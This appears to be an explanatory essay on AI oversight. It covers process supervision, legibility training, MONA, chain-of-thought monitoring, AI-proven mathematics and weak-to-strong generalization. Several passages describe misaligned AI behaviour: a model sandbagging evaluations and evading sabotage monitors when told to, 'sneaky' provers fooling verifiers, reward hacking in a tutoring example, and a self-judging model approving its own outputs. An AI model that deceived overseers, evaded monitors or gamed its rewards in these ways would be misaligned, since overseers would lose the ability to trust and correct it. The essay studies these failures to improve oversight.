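R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-assessment) × (grade of self-assessment)

A model scores higher for admitting a fault in its proof than for hiding it, and highest for fixing it. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect gets 0. The same proof with an accurate explanation of what is wrong gets 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

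As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the model checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets a 1. Unclear cases are discarded or sent to mathematicians.

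In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels altogether. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. Mathematicians assessed the final model's competition proofs and accepted its solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

If the verifier flags lemma 31 as wrong, a human supervisor only has to decide whether it is, which is easier than searching all fifty lemmas herself. But if the verifier flags nothing, she has no particular step to check. For the hardest problems, a proof had to pass 64 verification attempts, but as with human reviewers, repeated checks don't help against an error that all of them miss, such as one hidden in an obfuscated argument.

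### The cost of legible answers

A correct solution can still be very hard to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if a person or another trusted system can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and late in training much of its writing was unintelligible.

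Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They could reliably tell the original model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, but became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on questions the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. They might have done better with more time, so the experiment shows only that checking became harder.

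To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, called the prover, against a much smaller verifier that used about a thousandth of the computing power. They trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and the "sneaky" prover to write wrong ones that it would accept. After each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles.

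The reward that worked best for Kirchner and colleagues penalizes a correct but unconvincing solution more than a wrong one that is slightly convincing. A helpful solution that the verifier rates 0.5 above average earns 0.5 if it is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong. Any solution rated below average earns −1, even if it is correct. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well.

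By the end, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the helpful prover was correct much more often. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds, and a pilot study suggests that people found them harder to spot, although its design may have been flawed.

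The method worked only with a verifier of the right size. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the one that worked. When it was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would fix both problems. They also used known answers throughout, so the method as tested would not work on questions nobody can answer.

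The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by letting the model reason in any form and then write a separate, legible proof. R1's training partly follows this approach, because its helpfulness reward is based only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A reader can check the argument in the summary, but that argument might not describe how the model reached its answer.

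### Rewarding a step for what an overseer can foresee

Most tasks outside mathematics involve actions with consequences, and there an agent can do harm long before anyone sees the result. Farquhar and colleagues propose a form of process supervision for such tasks in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at time t with the rewards that follow it:

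rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, aₜ:

rₜ + aₜ

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can therefore learn to plan ahead, but only as far as the overseer thinks the plan is worthwhile.

Suppose a tutoring program can spend a lesson encouraging a pupil to prefer easy exercises. That lesson scores 1 point less than usual, but the pupil then rates each of the next five lessons 1 point higher. Ordinary training credits the lesson with −1 + 5 = +4, so the program learns to do it again. Under MONA, an overseer who sees no educational value in the lesson gives it no approval, so its total is −1.

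The same arithmetic shows that the method may keep the program from learning useful techniques if the overseer can't see their value. Suppose the program instead teaches a dull technique that will improve the next five lessons. If the overseer sees how it would help and gives it 3 points of approval, the total is +2 and the program learns the technique. If she can't see how it would help, the total is −1 and the program drops it. An overseer might have rejected AlphaGo's move 37 for the same reason.

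This sacrifices less competence than it may seem, because the overseer only has to recognise a good step, not think of it. Within a single step, the model can also use skills she lacks, learned from pretraining or from the immediate reward. Assistants could extend her foresight by explaining a step's likely consequences, as in recursive reward modelling. But if she waits to see how things turn out before approving, outcomes influence the reward again, which removes the protection.

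MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. The tutoring program could still write one misleading lesson plan that wins undeserved approval. *MONA* argues that this is easier to deal with than a scheme spread over many steps, each of which may look harmless. Developers can choose how much of the agent's foresight comes from approval and how much from ordinary training, so they can give up some protection for more competence.

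### How far written reasoning can be relied on

Developers now also read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, to look for signs of misbehaviour. Several OpenAI researchers called this form of oversight valuable but "fragile" in a paper they co-wrote in mid-2025, according to Gizmodo. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that written steps might not reflect the reasoning inside the network.

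OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports that this kind of monitoring has become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

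These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to hide something, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence of good behaviour for Astra than for Sol, because a model that can leave things out may look the same as one with nothing to hide. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

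Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers more than once, so they can do more work before writing each word. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could not read the reasoning steps at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. A fixed number of layers also limits how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and looping would loosen that limit.

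How much this matters depends on what the supervisor is using the text for. If a model gives her a proof, she can check it even if the model found the result another way. If it recommends an economic policy, there may be no proof to check, and she may want to read the reasoning to find out whether the model considered the right things or was trying to mislead her. For that she needs a faithful record of the reasoning, because she can't rely on an argument written afterwards to show her this, even if the argument is sound.

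## Which account fits the mathematical results of 2025 and 2026?

Mathematics is a good test case because a model can prove something no person has proved, and a program can check every step. If the problem was truly open, the model cannot have memorised the answer. It must have built the proof from what it learned of human mathematics, from its practice at combining steps, or from trial and error.

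The checker in most of this work is Lean, a programming language in which both a theorem's statement and its proof are code. People and models build proofs from tactics, commands that each advance the argument one step. Suppose the goal is to show that for every whole number n there is a larger prime. One tactic can introduce p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. That leaves two smaller goals, to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n. After further tactics prove both, Lean's core program, the kernel, checks the complete proof.

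### How AlphaProof learns to prove theorems

DeepMind has described AlphaProof in much more detail than most companies describe their strongest systems. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, set out five stages:

1. A network with three billion parameters learns to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
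2. The network learns to imitate about 300,000 choices of tactic from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
3. A separate language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove these statements, using a tree search like AlphaZero's, and the network trains on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepts.
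5. For an especially hard problem, a generator writes a large set of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network trains on those in the same way.

The translations in the third stage do not have to be faithful. For example, n³ is at least n for every positive whole number n, but if the translator drops the word "positive", the claim becomes false and AlphaProof can disprove it with n = −2. Lean still checks the mistranslated statement correctly, so the network can learn from the attempt. People translated the test problems into Lean by hand, because a mistranslated test problem would be worthless.

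Each tactic costs AlphaProof one point, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into m smaller goals that it must all prove, the score G is that of the longest branch:

G = min(G₁, G₂, …, Gₘ)

A split that leaves goals needing 3 and 9 tactics scores −9, while one that leaves two goals needing 6 tactics each scores −6, although the total work is the same. This scoring rewards the network for splitting goals into parts of similar difficulty. The network learns how to split goals, whereas in iterated amplification a person decides how to split the question.

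### What each source contributes to AlphaProof

The table shows how many problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation, measured in time on one of Google's specialised chips. The Olympiad column covers past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates.

| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
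|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Practice against Lean added a great deal to the network's ability. By the end of the fourth stage, it could solve about 30% of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulated steps of search. Earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more search, so training did more than speed up the search for proofs they could already find.

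The benefit of the variants is harder to separate from the benefit of more computation. Extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplied the computation by 360 and solved another 10.5% of the Olympiad problems. If each further doubling had helped as much as the average doubling in that range, extending the search to 500 days would have added about 12 percentage points. Training on variants for that long added 14.6 points. Hubert and colleagues argue that the variants often lead to proofs that a longer search would miss, but their main results do not include a search that used as much computation as the training.

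AlphaProof uses human mathematics at nearly every stage. People wrote the pretraining text, the proofs in Mathlib and the million original problems, and AlphaProof can cite Mathlib's theorems without proving them again. The pretraining, which Hubert and colleagues call an "essential foundation", gives the network sensible tactics to try.

Decomposition lets the search settle each smaller goal separately. In the example about primes, one branch can fail and restart without affecting the other. The network still has to propose n! + 1, because checking cannot supply it.

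Competence takes more than a reliable checker. With training on variants, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Lean checks proofs equally strictly in all three, so the difference must have another cause, such as the network's knowledge or the difficulty of expressing combinatorial arguments in Lean.

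At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved, taking two to three days for each. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of possible answers and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Another DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to one point short of a gold medal. The result is evidence of how the sources of competence work together, but the performance was not superhuman.

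### Open problems on a fixed budget

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test made from 68 of the 652 that were still open. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. A model has $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each one in Lean. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline collection of mathematics papers.

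GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and the other four models solved none. Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
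| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although the successful attempts look cheap on their own. Astra tried most of the problems it didn't solve between two and five times. These failures do not show that the problems were beyond it, because even if it could solve a problem one time in ten, it would fail three attempts in a row 73% of the time.

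The model's perfect record on problem 74 does not show that it already encoded the counterexample either. One attempt can last many hours, during which the model tests ideas and delegates work to other agents. An attempt is therefore closer to a full search than to a single sample in a pass@k test.

The test is also harder than finding a proof, because the proof must be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that work went into formalising a deep theorem that the written proof could cite. A model might therefore find an argument but run out of money while formalising it.

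People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

That release came on 6 October, in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had written most of the material. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* counts 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI reports that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

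The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that one fixed procedure produced most of the results. Dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give a success rate, because one group can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the unsolved problems too.

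Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. This is a small example of the shared mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect when AI agents do research.

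Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives a figure of about a third for the original release, and OpenAI has said it would keep adding formal proofs. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

### Finding an old proof, extending one, or making a new one

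In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he did not know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. The retrieval was useful, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 could build such proofs itself.

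A result from October 2026 seems to extend earlier work. OpenAI claimed that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first part of a Millennium Prize problem, which also requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles.

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told the magazine that Balaban's programme had "no obvious showstoppers" but was very complicated. He believes ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. On this description, the model's advantage was that it could do a great deal of difficult work using an approach a person had found. Witten knows of no such approach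 to the second part of the problem and guesses a proof is far off.

This is roughly what one would expect if the competence came from composing known steps, but it is one mathematician's judgement of one proof, and critics dispute what the proof achieved.

The unit distance result is a better candidate for a new argument. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the result as a significant contribution that an AI system made autonomously. The model used a deep theorem that others had proved, but that theorem had not settled the conjecture, so the model still had to find an argument connecting the two.

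Even mathematicians may struggle to tell borrowed ideas from new ones. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. An outsider would need to know what information the model had received to settle the dispute.

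### What a Lean proof certifies

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the model that wrote it is unreliable. Epoch adds a program called Comparator, which confirms that the model proved exactly the statement it was given and used only permitted axioms. Users still have to trust Lean's kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in, but these are much easier to test than a language model's judgement.

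Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original problem meant. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten earlier OpenAI results that came with Lean proofs. Translating a single sentence about whole numbers may be easy, but experts disagree about whether the statement for Yang–Mills theory is the right one.

A committee of five physicists compared OpenAI's formal version with the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, replies that the proof establishes only "weak existence", which roughly means that a series of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties the theory needs. The official problem specifically excludes such a solution unless other techniques establish those properties. Both sides can agree that the Lean code is valid and still disagree about whether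 it answers half of the prize problem.

A formal proof may also differ from the written one that people read. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But Lean has not checked the argument in the paper, which is what people would study to learn why the theorem is true.

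Passing Lean's check also doesn't mean that anyone understands the idea. The physicists checked about a million lines of formal code against the claim, but they wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* describes a mathematician who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

Formal checking has become much faster. Quanta reports that in September, Anthropic's AI agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic's researchers could do the same in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

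This makes checkable steps practical for far longer arguments. But the improvement is recent, and Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors.

### Working out the source from outside

OpenAI has not published the training details needed to trace these abilities. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it has not even named the model behind the October release or published its prompts. So any claim about where the leading models got their mathematical skill is an inference from what they can do.

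The order of events is one clue. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's statement that its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof by 9 September and finished formalising it on 16 October. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI reported that developing the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. AlphaProof, by contrast, gets a response from Lean after every tactic. If OpenAI's account is complete, its model had to assess on its own whether a long argument was going well.

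That judgement must have come from earlier training, but the timing does not show which kind. The model could have learned it from human proofs, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or from training on its own successful reasoning.

OpenAI may also have used some self-play. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in the October release, because the questions were so specific or ran against expert opinion. They suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, as in *Absolute Zero*. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

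The evidence fits a combination in which pretraining supplies known methods and reinforcement learning makes the model better at choosing and joining them. Pure elicitation explains GPT-5's literature search well, but a finished proof of an open problem could not have been in the training text. Learning from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did, fits the evidence poorly because the best-described proofs rely on earlier human work. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning taught these models to combine methods or made them do reliably what they could already do occasionally.

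### Work that no program can check

In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems that had no exact checker and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The problems came from specialised areas of mathematics where correctness is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after hearing from experts the company thought at least five attempts were probably right, but experts had found a mistake in one that it had been confident about. A supervisor who could not judge the proofs would have had little reason to doubt the flawed one.

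Mathematical writing offers a closer comparison, because Lean can check only part of the work in a given manuscript. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop, according to Infobae, though Sutherland expects most of the results to hold up. One would expect this unevenness if the model's skill came largely from checkable rewards, since clear explanation has no exact test. Alternatively, OpenAI may have put less effort into the writing. The company has promised better explanations in future releases, and Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

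The best model for mathematics is not necessarily the best for other work, even software, where tests can check the code. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra a record score of 170 on its index of mathematical ability. On the software engineering index, Astra scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. The gap is small, and Astra is still strong at programming.

Even in mathematics, a checker cannot assess everything. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, while research also involves inventing new ones. Lean can verify a theorem about a new kind of object, but not whether the object is worth studying. Mathematicians usually learn that over years, as they see which definitions lead to other results.

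Economic advice is even harder. A model could prove in Lean that a tax raises revenue under a given set of equations, but the supervisor would still have to decide whether those equations describe the economy.

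## Can weak supervision and checked steps be combined?

Many tasks, such as giving tax advice, mix checkable and uncheckable parts, so a supervisor might use decomposition for some judgements and weak-to-strong training for others.

*Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Ansh, 2023) argues that the two approaches address different parts of one problem. Decomposition is a form of scalable oversight, which helps the supervisor produce better labels. Weak-to-strong training deals with the errors that remain. Suppose the supervisor labels 70% of mathematical statements correctly alone and 85% with help. Weak-to-strong training then has to overcome errors in 15% of the labels instead of 30%.

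One of Ansh's examples resembles iterated amplification, except that the model learning from the combined answers is stronger than the copies that helped produce them. He suggests adding noise to those answers, hoping the stronger model will learn something more robust than how to simulate the group. Burns and colleagues found that student models overcome random errors more easily than predictable ones, but adding noise doesn't remove the predictable errors.

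Researchers had a practical reason to study weak supervision and checked steps separately. Burns and colleagues used a supervisor at about GPT-2's level, which was far too weak to split up a task or use an assistant's critique. A supervisor that can do both is usually closer in ability to the student, so there is a smaller gap to study.

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed several ways to combine the two approaches in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023). In one, people and models split a task into pieces that they cannot split further. A reward model, trained on human preferences with weak-to-strong methods, then judges those pieces. In another, people judge some debates and a strong model learns to extend their judgements to new ones. Developers could also train a model with one approach and test it with the other.

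Leike aimed to supervise models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level in effective pretraining compute, a target he called a rough guess. He guessed that simple weak-to-strong training might cover one order of magnitude and that the relative ease of judging answers might cover another one or two, leaving one or two for scalable oversight. Adding these contributions assumes that they don't overlap, but a reward model trained on weak labels already benefits from judging being easier.

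His main worry was that using weak-to-strong training where nobody can check the result requires a "leap of faith". A superhuman model could recognise when people were unable to check its work, and might deceive them then. He therefore preferred to use weak-to-strong training to validate other methods or reduce the number of labels they need.

### Training a judge on easy problems

People can also avoid giving unreliable labels by judging only problems they understand. They train an evaluator on those problems, then use it to judge harder ones, a strategy called easy-to-hard generalisation. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this strategy in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* on competition mathematics graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained evaluators with process supervision, using only the step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected for problems from levels 1 to 3.

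The evaluator then scored a model's attempts at problems from every level. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the attempts that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If five attempts give 42 with scores of 0.1 each, and two give 17 with scores of 0.6 each, then 17 wins by 1.2 to 0.5. Weighted voting beat ordinary voting, by a wider margin on the hard problems. An evaluator with 7 billion parameters could even improve the results of a generator with 34 billion.

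Using the evaluator as a reward for reinforcement learning helped less. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model, this time with automatically generated step labels.

| Training | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
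| Then reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator's scores as well | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The last model's overall accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on the easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the last model solved about 42 of roughly 262 hard problems, compared with about 39 before reinforcement learning. With a different training algorithm, adding hard problems lowered accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. Sun and colleagues also used validation problems from all five levels to choose which version of each model to keep, so correct answers to hard problems had some influence on that choice.

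In this method, people or an automatic procedure check steps only on the easy problems. The evaluator then judges hard problems using what it learned about sound reasoning from pretraining and from the labels on easy problems, and nobody checks whether that knowledge applies to them.

Later evidence on how well training generalises across difficulty is mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten bands of difficulty, then fine-tuned models on one band at a time. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew, and sometimes the models did worse than they had without fine-tuning. The study tested models that answer questions, not evaluators, so it doesn't refute the claim that judging generalises better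 than solving.

It does show that choosing the easy cases is a problem, because human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to what was difficult for models. On one mathematics dataset, the correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was −0.08. Problems that people can easily check may therefore include some that are hard for the model, and those people can't check may be hard for it in a different way.

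*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) partly supports the original result. Training on easy instances of a procedure improved performance on harder ones with every method tested except plain fine-tuning. But training on a procedure in one representation barely improved performance on the same procedure in another, and sometimes worsened it. This counts against one of Ansh's hopes, that training models on demanding subjects people can judge, such as cryptography, would carry over to AI safety research. He had expected generalising between subjects to be easier than generalising to harder problems.

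An overseer can at least measure a verifier's accuracy before relying on it. *PRIME* (2026) tested verifiers on 2,530 difficult university-level science and engineering problems and found that they often missed flawed derivations. A verifier's accuracy on this test strongly predicted how much a model improved when trained with that verifier (R² above 0.92). However, to build the test, someone had to know which derivations were flawed.

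### Debate before labelling

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested a version of the combined approach in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For each question, two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model argued for opposite answers over three turns. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller Qwen models to judge the questions, giving each one transcripts from a different set of debates. They then averaged the four models' judgements and used the averages as labels to train the larger model.

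The table compares students trained this way with students trained on labels from a single small model without debate. Each student's PGR is in brackets.

| Dataset | Supervisor without debate | Student without debate | Student with debate | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0% | 91.5% (44.1%) | 92.6% (76.5%) | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0% | 88.0% (51.3%) | 88.7% (69.2%) | 89.9% |
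| Common-sense reading | 87.5% | 88.2% (30.4%) | 88.8% (56.5%) | 89.8% |
| Preferred chatbot replies | 48.8% | 49.5% (35.0%) | 50.2% (70.0%) | 50.8% |

Debate improved accuracy on all four datasets, but only by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. These gains look large as PGR because the whole gap was at most 3.9 points. The last row is close to meaningless because even the model trained on correct labels barely did better than random guessing.

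It is also unclear how much of the gain came from debate. When only one small model read the transcripts, the student's accuracy was at most 0.2 points higher than without debate, and using four models that read the same transcripts did little better. Most of the gain came from averaging over four different sets of debates, and *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports no comparison with four supervisors that read no debates. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had already tried using debate to help label the same science questions, though the later paper describes its result as the first demonstration of such a combination.

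Li et al. (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closer to decomposition. Their strong model breaks each labelling decision into a short tree of simpler questions, and the weak model chooses the most informative ones and uses them to decide the label. They report that this worked on six preference datasets. But the strong model writes the questions, so the weak model may miss anything they leave out.

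### Transferring an improvement instead of an answer

Imitating a weaker model can make a stronger one worse. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, avoid this by transferring only what the weak model learned from reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solutions and a teacher scores each token. Here the score is the difference between two versions of the teacher:

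score = log(probability after reinforcement learning) − log(probability before)

Suppose training raised the small model's chance of re-checking a calculation from 2% to 8%. Re-checking then scores log 4, or about 1.4, so the student learns to do it more often. If the small model had a 60% chance of making a certain mistake both before and after training, that mistake scores zero, whereas ordinary distillation would have taught the student to make it.

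On AIME 2024, the small teacher scored 51.3% after training, while a larger student started at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%, but the new method raised it to 63.1%. Another student's score rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The transfer itself took about four hours on eight processors.

The small model had learned from answers that a program could check, so this experiment did not involve an unreliable supervisor. But it suggests a way to use one, which is to train a small model on steps people can judge, then transfer the improvement to a model whose steps they can't. Feng and colleagues did not test this, and any bad habits the small model picked up in training would transfer too. The scores also became unreliable when the student wrote text unlike anything the small models would write, as a superhuman student might often do, and higher scores sometimes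 went with lower accuracy.

### When the helper and the student make the same mistakes

Combining the approaches helps most when the checks catch the mistakes that generalisation gets wrong. Suppose the student is wrong on 10% of cases and the checker misjudges 10%. The chance that both fail on the same case is:

P(both fail) = ab + r · √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, both fail on 1% of cases. If r is 0.5, both fail on 5.5%, even though neither is less accurate. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes, so the correlation could rise as models improve.

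Training can make this much worse. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes what happens when one model both writes answers and judges them. The model can raise its reward by writing better answers or by judging the same answers more generously, and nothing in training favors better answers. In the experiment, the model came to approve almost everything, and its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

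A checker can be useful even when it shares its origins with the model it checks. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used the same model to propose and criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. On three of five pairs of models, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. On the other two pairs, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a criticism to read.

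A single criticism provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that extra rounds did help when the judge had to answer in under fifty words without reasoning first. Preliminary tests with its usual judge showed no such advantage. A follow-up by Elasky's team, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and found that debate helped on five of eight pairs.

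These experiments show that shared failure can happen and that a critic can help even when it shares the proposer's parameters. They don't measure how often a combined system fails because its parts share errors. Lang and colleagues used the same base model for the debaters and the student, so a false belief they all shared could have gone unchallenged. A direct test would keep the helper's accuracy fixed, vary how closely its errors match the student's, and count the cases where both are wrong.

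### Reviewing a payments program

Suppose a model has rewritten a company's payments software, which runs to 200,000 lines, and a supervisor must decide whether to release it. She can't read it all. She might divide the judgements like this:

| Judgement | Method | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does each function do what its description requires? | Decompose the review, with critics proposing inputs that should make a function fail | Functions pass separately but fail together |
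| Does the program handle past payments correctly? | Test by results, replaying old payments in an isolated copy | It passes the replay but fails on new kinds of payment |
| Will the design be easy to change later? | Leave to a model trained on experienced reviewers' ratings | Changes it rated as easy take the longest |

For the first judgement, she should run each input that a critic proposes to check whether the critic's objection is right. She also needs to check whether the functions fit together. If one sends an amount in euros and the next reads it as cents, each may match its own description while customers pay a hundredth of what they owe.

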